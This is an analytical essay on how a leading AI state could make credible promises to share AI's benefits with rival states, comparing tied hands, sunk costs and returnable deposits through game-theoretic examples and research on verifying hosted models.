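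The design is useful against a state with a Security Council veto. Such a state could block an ordinary vote to punish it. Under snapback, the penalty takes effect unless the Council votes to stop it, and another permanent member could veto that vote. Governments still have to carry out the penalty, however, and when Britain, France and Germany triggered the Iranian snapback in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Patell and Guest also point to a dilemma over false alarms. If the Council can halt the penalty, a powerful state may find a way to make it do so, but if it can't, a mistaken accusation could do great damage.

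A leading state could combine several instruments so that it cannot undo them all at once. Repealing a domestic statute, for example, would not cancel a contract governed by English law.

### Whether voters would punish a broken promise to foreigners

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their own country seemed to benefit. A promise to share gives more reason for doubt, because the money that the leading state withholds stays at home, whereas a war of conquest might frighten or shame some of the voters it was supposed to benefit.

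Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, used a randomized survey experiment to test reactions to broken trade agreements. People who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little when told their leader had broken one. Only those with no opinion on trade policy were affected. If the same is true of sharing AI benefits, the penalty for breaking a promise would be smallest where public opinion is already settled. Voters who favour sharing might still punish a leader for stopping, but more because they oppose the change in policy than because the leader broke a promise.

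Leaders can also change their supporters' minds. Arias and Bassan-Nygate surveyed Americans shortly before Trump's second inauguration, then contacted some of them again after the government announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement. Republican support for the agreement had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. A government that abandons a promise to share AI's benefits may likewise persuade its voters that the promise was a bad deal, so they would punish it less for breaking the promise.

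Other evidence is more favourable to tying hands. Casler (2024) finds in experiments in the United States that candidates who play down climate pledges may lose support. The proposed explanation is that emissions targets give voters a simple benchmark for judging whether politicians honour a pledge. This suggests that a leader should promise a fixed percentage of AI revenue rather than a "fair share". *Is There a Trump Effect?*, by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, reports an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition in which voters of both parties punished Trump about equally for empty threats. That finding may not extend to broken promises to share benefits, because an empty threat makes a country look weak, whereas a president can present a cancelled payment to a rival as patriotism.

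Voters' disapproval may also fail to stop a government. An article in Just Security uses several years of polling to argue that American voters did not want the recent withdrawals from international bodies, but the government went ahead with them.

A finding about actual disputes between states is more troubling for the argument. *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* reports that audience costs reduce the likelihood of conflict only when commitment problems are not the main concern. A dominant leader's promise to share is a commitment problem. The finding is consistent with the game, in which a penalty of at least G would solve the problem, but it suggests that the penalties voters impose are usually much smaller than G.

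A leading state that wants its promise to be believed should rely on voters as little as it can. Courts and creditors can enforce a contract without sympathising with foreigners. Domestic companies that earn money by supplying the recipients would also have their own reasons to oppose a default.

### Why states usually keep their hands free

In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states threatening war generally prefer to keep the freedom to stay out of it. By his account, all alliance treaties since 1945 contain flexible language that lets a signatory stand aside without breaking the treaty. He also argues that American presidents did not intend the small garrisons they sent to Berlin and elsewhere in Europe to be tripwires, troops whose deaths would have forced the United States to fight. States are more likely to sink costs than to tie their hands, and when they do tie them, they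 do so as loosely as they can. Reiter thinks states avoid tying their hands partly because some forms of it would work, and would drag them into a war they did not want.

Reiter limits the claim to commitments to go to war. On other issues, governments weigh credibility against flexibility and accept tighter limits when inflexibility is less dangerous. Political scientists have described fixed exchange rates and balanced-budget laws as ways for governments to tie their own hands. A leading AI state should be more willing to bind itself to share revenue than to defend an ally, because an unwanted payment costs only money, while an unwanted war could destroy the country.

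The reluctance may return when the leader shares technology, because a recipient could use it against the leader. The leader also has a bargaining reason to stay flexible. Patell and Guest worry that a state known to be able to bind itself may face pressure to make unreasonable commitments. Sharing is more exposed to this pressure than restraint, because a rival that wins a binding 5 percent can ask for 10 percent. Such demands have a limit, since the leader would lose only 10 from resistance in the example and would not give up more than that to avoid it.

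A leader is therefore likely to insist on exceptions, especially for safety, and these could make the promise meaningless. Reiter finds no clear violations of alliance treaties since 1945, after accounting for their flexible language. A leader could likewise comply with a sharing treaty that has a broad safety exception while sharing very little. A rival should look closely at who decides whether an exception applies. If the leader decides alone, it can stop sharing without breaking its promise or facing the penalty. If a panel that includes the recipients decides, the leader can still withhold a dangerous model, but it has to convince the panel that the danger is real.

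## The case for sinking costs

A leader that sinks costs pays up front, whereas a penalty for default has to work later, when the leader may be strong enough to ignore it. Suppose a leading AI state spends heavily on power grids and data centres in other countries while its rival still has a working AI programme. The rival sees the payment before it decides whether to stand aside, and can still resist if the payment does not convince it. This approach does not rely on a court ruling against the leader later or on voters sympathising with foreigners.

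A sunk cost does not bind the leader, so it can only show that the leader would share voluntarily. The case for sinking costs therefore depends on whether sincere leaders are willing to pay more to send this signal than insincere ones are.

A leading AI state that announces a large fund for AI in poorer countries sinks no cost until it pays the money. Quek similarly points out that the United States sinks the cost of a foreign base when it builds the base, not when it announces it. The payment also has to be substantial, since Quek's experiments found that a small sunk cost persuaded people no better than a free signal.

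### How costly acts build trust in Kydd's theory

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the best-known theory of how states can use costly acts to win each other's trust. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He extended the argument in a 2005 book. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains and tests the extended argument.

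In Kydd's game, two states play two rounds, and in each round they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner, and a hostile state prefers the reverse. Each state knows only its own type. The stakes in the first round can be smaller or larger than in the second.

Yoder and Haynes illustrate the game with simple payoffs. Either type of state gets 0 if neither side cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates alone. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its partner. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other is benign. The table shows a state's expected total payoff if benign states trust a partner that cooperates in the first round and refuse to deal with one that does not.

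| First-round stakes, as a multiple of second-round stakes | Benign state cooperates first | Benign state refuses | Hostile state cooperates first | Hostile state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

When the first-round stakes are low, a hostile state also does better by cooperating, because it can then exploit its partner's trust in the second round. When the stakes are high, even a benign state won't risk cooperating. When they are between 0.5 and 1, only benign states cooperate, so cooperating shows that a state is benign. If the chance that the other side is benign is only one in ten, this range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25, but it doesn't disappear. Kydd therefore argues that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". *Peace Talk and Conflict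 Traps* (2025) describes the same two failures in another model of reassurance, where bad types copy a signal that requires too little sacrifice and nobody sends one that requires too much.

The theory works because a hostile state gives up more by cooperating than a benign state does. Both types lose the same amount if the other side takes advantage of them, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit its partner, which a benign state did not want to do.

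Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicts. Benign players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But when players began with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, 60 to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Initial mistrust thus mattered more than Kydd's theory predicts, which suggests that a leading state may struggle to reassure a rival that already distrusts it.

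Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1987, Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. *Trust or verification?*, by Wheeler, Baker and Considine, examines how the treaty was made. A year after signing it, Gorbachev announced, without asking for anything in return, that the Soviet army would cut 500,000 troops. Giving up those forces would have been easier for a Soviet government that wanted only security than for one that needed them to attack western Europe.

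Gorbachev gave up forces that an aggressor could have used at once, but a leading AI state's best chance to exploit its rival comes later, once it is dominant. If it is generous before then, it gives up little that it could already take, so an insincere leader can imitate that generosity much more easily.

### Why sunk costs reveal nothing in Patell and Guest's game

Patell and Guest prove that no sunk cost can separate the two types of leader in their game. Suppose the rival accepts any leader that pays m and resists any leader that does not. A sincere leader gets −m if it pays and −10 if it refuses, so it will pay at most 10. An insincere leader gets 100 − m if it pays and later breaks its promise, and −10 if it refuses, so it will pay up to 110. The rival would have to demand at least 110 to deter an insincere leader, and a sincere leader would refuse to pay that too.

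In general, the sincere leader will pay up to c and the insincere one up to G + c. The proof applies to a promise to share as well as to a promise of restraint, because it requires only that G is positive. But the gap is much narrower for a small share. If the share is worth only 5, the insincere leader will pay up to 15 and the sincere one still up to 10.

Even when the rival might not accept, the insincere leader would still pay more than the sincere one. If a payment gave the leader only a 50% chance that the rival would accept, the sincere leader would pay up to 5 and the insincere one up to 55.

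Patell and Guest also find that an insincere leader's fear of leaving its advantage unused cannot make sunk costs informative, though it can with tied hands. A leader that has only sunk costs can break its promise without further penalty, so it never has to leave its advantage unused. The same reasoning applies to installment costs.

A sunk cost might also help indirectly, because voters may dislike a broken promise more when it wastes resources. A government that spent heavily to win foreign trust, then lost that trust by breaking its promise, could look incompetent even to voters who don't care about the foreigners. But this effect works by tying the leader's hands, and it would be weak if those voters valued the withheld share much more than the money spent.

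### When a sincere leader would pay more

The proof depends on how much the sincere leader gains from a peaceful, shared outcome. Patell and Guest set each type's payoff from a kept promise at zero. The zero is only a choice of scale, but they also assume that resistance gives both types a payoff of −c. The sincere leader therefore gains nothing from acceptance except avoiding the conflict.

A leader that wants to share may gain much more. It may care about people in other countries, or believe that the world will be safer if other states have a stake in AI. Let S be the value it places on the shared outcome, apart from the value of avoiding conflict. Patell and Guest do not include S in their game, so the results below extend the game and do not come from their paper.

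The sincere leader will now pay up to S + c, while the insincere leader will still pay only up to G + c. A sunk cost can therefore separate them if S is greater than G. With S at 150, any payment between 110 and 160 works. If the payment is 130, the sincere leader ends up with 20, which is better than −10. An insincere leader that paid the same would end up with −30, so it accepts resistance instead.

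An act can also separate sincere from insincere leaders if it costs the insincere leader more. It must cost the insincere leader at least (G + c)/(S + c) times as much. With S at 0, the sincere leader will bear a cost of at most 10, so the ratio must be at least 11. The required ratio is smaller if the sincere leader places some value on sharing.

| Value of the shared outcome to a sincere leader (S) | Most it would pay | How many times as much the act must cost an insincere leader |
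|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 22 | 5 |
| 45 | 55 | 2 |
| 100 | 110 | 1 |

A sunk cost, like a moderate penalty, can also be useful if it deters only some insincere leaders. The rival in the earlier example puts the chance of insincerity at 30% and resists if there is no signal. Suppose half of the insincere leaders would gain 50 by cheating and the other half 100. If S is 60 and the rival demands a payment of 65, sincere leaders pay, since they would pay up to 70. The insincere leaders with less to gain would pay at most 60, so they refuse, but those with more to gain still pay. The chance of insincerity among leaders that pay falls to about 18%, below the 20% that the rival can tolerate, so the rival accepts them.

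### Which leaders and acts could meet the conditions

Whether S is greater than G depends on what the leader values and what it has promised, so a rival cannot tell from the payment alone. Many advantages of peace do not count towards S. Trade, for example, also enriches an insincere leader while it waits to cheat, so it raises the amount both types will pay and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

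Promising a smaller share lowers G. This helps if S comes mainly from living in a more stable world, because a modest share might be enough to secure that stability. It helps less if S comes from the good that the benefits do abroad, because S then shrinks with the share. S is also more likely to exceed G for a promise of money than for a promise of advanced chips or model weights, because a state that AI has made very rich may have little use for extra cash but will still value technology that protects its lead.

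To hurt an insincere leader much more than a sincere one, an act would have to damage plans that only the insincere leader has. Publishing the weights of a strong AI model might do this, because a leader that intends to charge other countries monopoly prices would lose that income, while one that intended to provide cheap access would lose far less. Licensing chipmaking technology abroad would similarly hurt a leader that wants to use the supply of chips as leverage.

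It is hard to make such an act 11 times as costly to an insincere leader as to a sincere one. Terrorists and hostile states can also get published weights, which worries both kinds of leader. Yoder argues that when a friendly gesture is dangerous for honest states, they make only weaker gestures, which dishonest states can copy more easily. A twofold difference is much more plausible, but it is enough only if the sincere leader also values sharing fairly highly, at least 45 in the example.

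A rival should also be careful about inferring that a leader who pays nothing doesn't intend to share. Yoder notes that a rising state with friendly aims may leave a stronger state to pay for things that benefit both. In the late nineteenth century, the protectionist United States relied on Britain to keep world markets open, and Britain found it hard to tell whether the Americans shared its aims. A leading AI state might likewise let other rich countries fund AI in poorer ones while intending to share its own gains later.

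### Burning resources and giving them away

The purest sunk cost is burning money, which benefits nobody. A leading AI state could come close by scrapping a stock of advanced chips. Pausing the training of new models would be a similar sacrifice, but it would also shrink the state's lead. The American lead is about three months by Raschka's measure, so a pause of that length could erase it. The leader would then depend more on its partners.

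Burning money costs both types the same amount, so it can separate them only if S is greater than G. If an insincere leader would gain 100 by withholding a share worth 100, a sincere leader has to burn at least 110 to prove that it will deliver, so handing over the share would be cheaper. The leader may be unable to hand it over because the AI revenue doesn't exist yet, but then it probably can't afford to burn 110 either.

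A gift on top of the promised share can cost a sincere leader much less than an insincere one. If a sincere leader values each dollar in the recipient's hands at 91 cents, a gift of 110 has a net cost to it of about 10, while an insincere leader bears the full 110. The gift therefore meets the elevenfold condition even when S is 0, which burning money cannot do.

The assumption about the sincere leader is more plausible than it may sound, because a leader that would share when free to keep everything already values the shared dollars about as much as its own. But it may value them that much only once it is rich. If the rival asks for a large gift before then, while schools and armies at home still need the money, the same leader may refuse. Some leaders might also keep a promise because they value their word, without caring much about the recipient, and for them a gift is as expensive as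 burning the money.

An early instalment of the promised share works differently, by reducing what the rival has to lose. Suppose the leader delivers 60 of a promised 100 before the rival stands aside. An insincere leader will readily do this, because it can still withhold 40, so the rival learns nothing about whether the leader is sincere. But if the rival's loss from being cheated falls in proportion, from 50 to 20, it will accept the lead as long as the chance of insincerity is at most 50%, compared with 20% before.

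Gifts can also strengthen the recipient enough to reduce G, the insincere leader's gain from breaking its promise. Chips and trained engineers might allow the recipient to compete with the leader or retaliate if deliveries stop. If the recipient could inflict a loss of 70 on a leader that defaults, G would fall from 100 to 30. If it could inflict a loss of 100, even an insincere leader would keep its promise.

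Such a gift is no longer a pure sunk cost, because it changes the leader's later decision, as mobilization does in Slantchev's model. The leader also gives up part of its lead, since the recipient can use the same chips and engineers to catch up. A rival should therefore ask what a gift would let it do if the leader later stopped sharing. Food aid would protect the rival less than a shipment of chips, even if it showed more generosity.

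### Payment as an investment in being left alone

An ambitious leader can use a costly gift to keep others from opposing it for a few years while it builds its lead. Yoder finds that rising states generally have this incentive. A state with hostile aims often cooperates while it is weak, because open hostility would provoke others into stopping its rise. In the early 2000s, China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. Some observers pointed out that even a China with such ambitions would have cooperated to avoid containment and keep growing. American officials could not tell whether China had those ambitions.

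In the promise game, an insincere leader that pays 60 avoids a loss of 10 and can later gain 100. The more it hopes to take, the more it is willing to pay. If S is 0, a sincere leader would never pay more than 10, so a gift of 60 could come only from an insincere one. A suspicious rival could then reasonably treat unusual generosity as a sign of insincerity.

Some ambitious leaders will be too impatient to make the investment. According to Yoder, in models of reassurance the greediest states consistently pursue their aims at once, even though others then oppose them. But this depends on there being something valuable to seize now, and a leading AI state may expect nearly all of its gains to come later.

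A better response for the rival is to reduce the possible return on the investment. Yoder describes a strategy of limited containment that a state maintains however cooperatively the other behaves. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, because it will face some opposition anyway. For a rival in AI, this could mean keeping a smaller programme of its own to replace at least part of what the leader might withhold.

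Suppose S is 60, and the rival's programme costs either type of leader 5 but cuts G from 100 to 40. The insincere leader will now pay at most 45 for acceptance, while the sincere one will pay up to 65, so a payment of 50 separates them. Without the programme, the insincere leader would have paid up to 110 and the sincere one only 70, so no payment could have separated them.

This answer works only if the rival keeps a programme that the leader may want it to close. If the leader will share only after the rival closes its programme, G stays at 100, and an ambitious leader will again outbid a sincere one.

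## The case for deposits returned only when the promise is kept

A returnable deposit combines sinking costs with tying hands. The leader pays before the rival stands aside, as with a sunk cost, but gets the deposit back only if it later shares the benefits, so it also has a reason to keep its promise, as with tied hands. Quek found that even a small cost of this kind makes a threat more believable, and expects deposits to have a psychological effect as well. Because people tend to care more about recovering a loss than about making an equal gain, a deposit may bind a leader slightly more than its size suggests.

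### How large the deposit has to be

Patell and Guest find that, as with tied hands, a deposit can make both types of leader share if and only if m is at least G, which is 100 in the example. Both types then post the full deposit, share, and get the deposit back. But a leader that offers too little loses more than it would with tied hands. If it deposited only 60, it would meet resistance and lose 70, which is the 60 it had already paid plus 10 from the resistance.

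The sociologist Werner Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, reaches the same condition from a different problem. An employer must decide whether to train an employee, who may then leave for a better job. Before the training, the employee can agree to repay some of its cost if they leave early. Raub calls this agreement a hostage and shows that it can secure the employer's trust if the employee values what they would forfeit more than the gain from leaving.

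Raub adds that a forfeited hostage can compensate the victim, which Patell and Guest's game leaves out. Suppose the holder pays a forfeited deposit to the rival, who values it as much as the leader does. With a deposit of 40, an insincere leader would still gain 60 by cheating, but the rival's loss would fall from 50 to 10, the same as its loss from resisting. The rival could then accept the lead even if it did not trust the leader at all. Compensation suits a promise to share much better than a promise not to attack, because an attack could destroy the state that was meant to collect it.

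A rival that receives more than it lost from a breach has a reason to provoke or invent one. If it received the whole deposit of 100, it would end up with 50 when the leader cheated and 0 when the leader shared. The agreement could instead pay the rival 50, enough to cover its loss, and give the rest to other countries.

The leader should also get its deposit back if the rival resists anyway. Otherwise the leader would lose 110 in all, and the rival could threaten to resist unless it got much more than the original share.

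### Who holds the penalty

Once the rival has accepted the lead, a deposit of 100 and a tied-hands penalty of 100 give the leader the same incentives. To impose the penalty, though, voters, legislators and foreign governments would have to decide to punish a leader that has become very powerful, which might hurt them too. The holder of a deposit already has the asset and only has to refuse to return it. Patell and Guest count this as an advantage of deposits.

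*Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) recommends deposits for similar reasons. No strong authority can punish sovereign states that break an environmental treaty, so the penalty must be heavy enough to deter them and one that somebody will actually impose. *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) describes a version designed for a laboratory experiment. Players first decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them join, they choose how much to contribute to a common good, and those who comply get their deposits back. Every member pays a deposit under that design, whereas a leading AI state has most of the temptation to cheat and would probably have to post most of the money.

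Somebody still has to judge whether the leader has kept its promise. If the leader recovers its deposit only when the recipients confirm each delivery, they can unfairly refuse to confirm. If the leader recovers the deposit unless the recipients prove a breach, it can dispute every complaint.

Patell and Guest consider making the forfeit automatic, as in the Iranian snapback. For example, evidence of an American first strike might trigger a switch that cuts power to important military data centres. A missed payment is easier to detect than a covert attack. If the leader withheld 30, the mechanism could lock assets worth 30 until it paid. This would work less well for promises to share technology, because an automatic system may not detect that the leader has sent a weaker model than it promised.

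Mistakes limit how large a deposit a sincere leader will accept. Raub notes that the simple hostage game implies that people would post hostages of any value, but real ones are usually modest. Suppose the leader has a 5% chance of losing its deposit through an error. A deposit of just over 100 would cost a sincere leader about 5 on average, which is less than the 10 it would lose from resistance. A deposit of 300 would cost it 15 on average, so it would refuse.

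### When the leader gets it back

Deposits are usually held in escrow, where an independent third party keeps an asset for the parties to a contract. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with escrow, the first of which is deciding when to return the deposit. If the leader gets its deposit back on a fixed date, or when its AI reaches a certain level, an insincere leader can wait until then, collect the deposit and break its promise.

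This is less of a problem if the leader has promised a fixed total, because each payment leaves it less to gain by stopping. Suppose it has promised ten yearly payments of 10 and deposited 100. After six payments it has only 40 left to withhold, so the holder can safely have returned 60 of the deposit by then. A deposit backing a promise not to attack can't be returned in stages like this, since a state that has held back for six years may gain just as much by attacking in the seventh. A promise to share a percentage of AI revenue indefinitely has the same problem, because there is always more to withhold.

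For promises without an end date, the leader could renew its deposit well before it expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for devices that enforce rules on AI chips. Users could irrevocably commit their devices to a set of rules for a fixed period, and agree to renew early so that others have some warning if one of them means to stop. A leader might likewise post a deposit for five years and renew it every three. If the leader failed to renew, its rival would have two years' notice, which would help only if the rival could rebuild its own AI programme in that time.

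Patell and Guest suggest returning the deposit a long time after the leader reaches some threshold in AI development. Adversaries could use that time to negotiate a new international order or to catch up. Recipients of AI benefits could use it to train engineers and find other suppliers, so they would lose less if the leader then stopped sharing.

Leaving money in escrow for a long time is expensive, even if the leader gets it all back. In the example, a sincere leader would pay at most 10 to avoid resistance. If it could earn 5 a year by investing the deposit elsewhere, it would rather face resistance than leave the money idle for more than two years.

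The leader avoids most of this cost if it can keep using what it has deposited. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely to train and run its models. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe a similar use for data centres on neutral territory, and suggest that states could gradually move more of their computing power there, in step with one another. However, people with physical access to the chips might steal the models running on them. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the leader would have to keep replacing them to maintain the deposit.

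### Keeping pace with growth

The size of the deposit is also hard to set, because an amount large enough to deter an insincere leader may be more than any government would agree to. For a promise to share, the deposit only has to match the value of the share. But if the leader has promised cash and already has the money, it could pay the rival now. A deposit makes more sense when the leader has promised something that doesn't exist yet, such as access to future models, or when it can pledge an asset too valuable to give away.

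A deposit also does little to bind a leader that can easily replace it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells the story of John Marshal, a twelfth-century English baron who gave King Stephen his son William as a hostage to guarantee an agreement. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William.

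If powerful AI made a state ten times richer, the state might care little about losing money it had deposited years earlier. The table shows what happens if the leader has promised a fixed percentage of its AI revenue and posted a deposit of 100 that never changes.

| AI revenue compared with the start | Gain from cheating (G) | Part of the gain that the deposit covers | Insincere leader's result if it cheats |
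|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | All | 0 |
| Twice as large | 200 | Half | 100 |
| Ten times as large | 1,000 | A tenth | 900 |

If the leader has promised a fixed sum, G stays at 100 and the deposit still covers it. But the rival then gets no share of the growth, and may come to see the fixed sum as a poor reward for having stood aside.

Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could increase as the leader's economy grows. The leader would then have to make further payments when it is already stronger, and it will make them only if losing the existing deposit would outweigh the gain from cheating. Suppose it has deposited 100 and its gain from cheating has just doubled to 200. An insincere leader would refuse to add another 100, stop sharing, forfeit the first 100 and come out 100 ahead. The leader therefore has to make each payment before its gain rises. That is feasible if AI revenue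 grows steadily, but a single breakthrough could multiply revenue before the next payment is due.

Shares in the leader's AI companies would grow in value without further payments. If the share price rose tenfold along with revenue, a deposit of 100 would become 1,000. But the companies would still be subject to the leader's laws, so its government could destroy most of the shares' value without taking them back from the holder. It could tax away the companies' profits, cancel the shares that foreigners hold, or move the best models into a new state-owned company.

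Patell and Guest also speculate about depositing things that powerful AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. An AI system could produce a perfect copy of a country's founding document, but not another original. A foreign museum could hold such an object, and its value might keep up with growth because richer buyers would compete for the same few objects. But a rival cannot easily tell how much the leader's government would mind losing it. The public might be outraged, but a government intent on keeping AI to itself might think the loss worth it. Land also stays scarce, but most of the leader's land is at home, where no foreign custodian could take it.

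A deposit that keeps pace with growth also makes mistakes more expensive. If the deposit were 1,000, a sincere leader with a 5% chance of losing it by mistake would lose 50 on average. If resistance still cost the leader only 10, it would agree to the deposit only if the chance of a mistake were below 1%.

### Whether the leader could take it back

A dominant leader might recover its deposit by force or steal it through a cyberattack. If it expects to succeed half the time, a deposit of 100 deters it no more than a secure deposit of 50 would. The deposit would then have to be 200 to offset a gain of 100 from breaking the promise, or 1,000 if the leader expects to succeed nine times in ten.

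Patell and Guest's partial remedy is for the holder to destroy the deposit as soon as it notices the leader attacking another state. The leader would then have to strike its victim and the holder at the same time, which is harder. But a leader that has promised to share benefits can keep delivering them until it has taken the deposit back, and only then stop. The holder must therefore be able to detect the theft itself and destroy the deposit before it is gone. Destroying it also leaves nothing to compensate the rival with.

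Still, a raid on a neutral country would be much more conspicuous than a late payment, and other states would find it harder to excuse. Dividing the deposit among several countries would make a raid more difficult. Harack and colleagues recommend using several neutral sites for a different reason, to prevent any single host from extracting concessions by threatening to shut its site down. A leader would want that protection too, since it would be trusting the hosts with some of its most valuable assets.

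### Why governments would hesitate

A state that puts major assets in foreign hands gives up some of its sovereignty. Patell and Guest write that such schemes lie "far outside" the usual range of national security policy. They think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to one today, and far from obvious that it should. They explore what might be possible if a preventive war seemed close and drastic measures were necessary.

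A promise to share will usually address a smaller danger than that, so it gives a government less reason to accept the loss of control. In the example, the leader puts 100 at risk to avoid a loss of 10. This costs nothing in the model because the deposit always comes back, but a finance ministry would count the lost earnings and the chance of error or theft.

Governments already accept some mutual dependence when a deal is profitable. *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, from NYU's Development Research Institute, describes a framework announced in May 2025 under which the United Arab Emirates would get a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and invest in data centres in the United States. Each commitment depended on the other. But the Emirati side buys its chips, so the United States would not forfeit them by breaking a later promise. The closest thing to a deposit is the Emirati capital, which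 is invested in the United States, the stronger state.

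## What a rival can observe

In the promise game, the rival sees the leader's signal and knows exactly what it costs. A real rival has to find out whether the leader has done what it announced, how much that cost the leader, and whether anyone would notice and punish a broken promise. Sunk costs usually leave visible evidence, but the rival may misjudge how much the leader gave up. A law or treaty that ties the leader's hands is also easy to see, but the penalty for breaking it lies in the future and depends on other people.

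### Spending that would have happened anyway

A leader cannot easily fake a power station in another country, because satellites can photograph it and the people who receive the electricity can confirm that it works. Outsiders can also track large shipments of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

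A rival will find it much harder to see what such an act costs the leader. Spending counts as a signal only if the leader would not have spent the money otherwise and will not earn it back. AI companies already spend heavily for commercial reasons. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If a company growing that fast opens a $5 billion data centre abroad, a rival cannot tell whether the company would have built it without a promise to share.

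Patell and Guest give the example of research on making AI models follow their specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants a model to behave. The United States could fund this research to show that it means to use AI with restraint. But developers and governments want models that follow instructions anyway, so Patell and Guest think the spending may be a weak signal unless the government also publicly declares its restraint. The research would be even weaker evidence that a leading state will honor a promise to share, because a state that intends to keep all the benefits also needs models that follow instructions.

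Subsidised exports raise the same doubt. A leader that sells AI chips to poorer countries at half price gives up income now, but it may win customers who later pay full price for its software. Harack and colleagues note that the reasons for transferring AI resources can range from purely commercial to purely political. For instance, a leader might offer cloud access to earn money abroad from its chips while keeping physical and legal control of them.

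Even slight uncertainty about how much a leader would have spent anyway can make its spending an unreliable signal. In the earlier example, where a sincere leader valued the shared outcome at S = 150, a sincere leader would pay up to 160 and an insincere one up to 110, so a payment of 130 showed that the leader was sincere. But if the leader would have spent 40 of the 130 anyway, the real cost is only 90, which an insincere leader would also pay.

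A rival that knew ordinary spending was 40 could ask for 170 instead. If it knows only that ordinary spending is between 0 and 60, no demand will reliably separate sincere leaders from insincere ones. It would have to ask for at least 170 to deter every insincere leader, but a sincere leader with no ordinary spending would refuse to pay more than 160. For a demand to work in this example, the range of uncertainty can be no wider than 50, the difference between S and G.

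The rival can narrow the range of possible costs to the leader by asking for a benefit that brings the leader little commercial gain. For example, a cash grant costs the leader its face value, unless the recipient has to spend it on the leader's products.

### Public laws and secret exemptions

A rival can read a statute or a treaty but cannot know whether judges, legislators and allies would enforce it. The leader may also have arrangements that the text does not mention. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show others its laws and its record of enforcing them, but would find it very hard to prove that it is not secretly acting against those laws.

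American defence law shows how few people may know about such arrangements. The Department of Defense protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs. If the Secretary of Defense gives a programme "waived" status, the department can omit information about the programme from its reports and tell only a few senior members and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest suggest barring waived status for programmes derived from AI.

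The rules on covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge, leave similar gaps. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving an operation and before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, and can keep the full committees uninformed beyond 180 days by stating that those circumstances continue. The president can also give notice afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed. Patell and Guest warn that Congress might remain uninformed indefinitely.

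They worry that this secrecy could conceal a weapon or an attack. A leader that had promised to share benefits could instead use secrecy to put some of them outside the promise. Suppose a law entitles other countries to the best AI model that American companies sell. The government could take a better model into a classified programme, and the law would not cover it. Legislators who did not know about the programme could not object to it or impose the penalty the rival was relying on. Income is harder to hide this way, because classified programmes mostly spend money rather than earn it.

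Opening secret programmes to more scrutiny could reassure a rival, but Patell and Guest caution that it might also suggest that new AI weapons are coming. Recipients of a share would learn that the leader had more to give and might ask for it, so even a sincere leader has some reason for secrecy.

### Late deliveries and weaker models

An open refusal to share is obvious, and so is a late delivery, whatever the excuse. A weaker model may go unnoticed.

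Computer scientists have studied a commercial version of this problem, in which a company advertises one AI model and secretly answers some or all requests with a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the original weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify a model by how it chooses among software tools. Their test caught the substitute in all 630 pairs of models they tried, but it also wrongly flagged 7% of cases in which an honest provider had added its own instructions.

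A dishonest provider can make detection harder by switching models only occasionally, which saves money while leaving most responses untouched (*API-TAIL*, 2026). Existing tests compare the service with the claimed model in one reference configuration, so an honest provider that merely changes its settings can also look dishonest (*CertClaim*, 2026).

A rival could run these tests on a model that anyone can download, such as Llama, but it has no copy of a leader's secret best model to compare against. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only the interface that ordinary users see. A rival might therefore discover that this month's model is weaker than last month's, but it could not discover that last month's was already weaker than the one the leader uses at home.

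Harack and colleagues suggest that the leading state could supply evidence directly from its hardware that the promised model is running and that nobody has altered it. This would show which model the recipient is using, but not whether the leading state has a better one.

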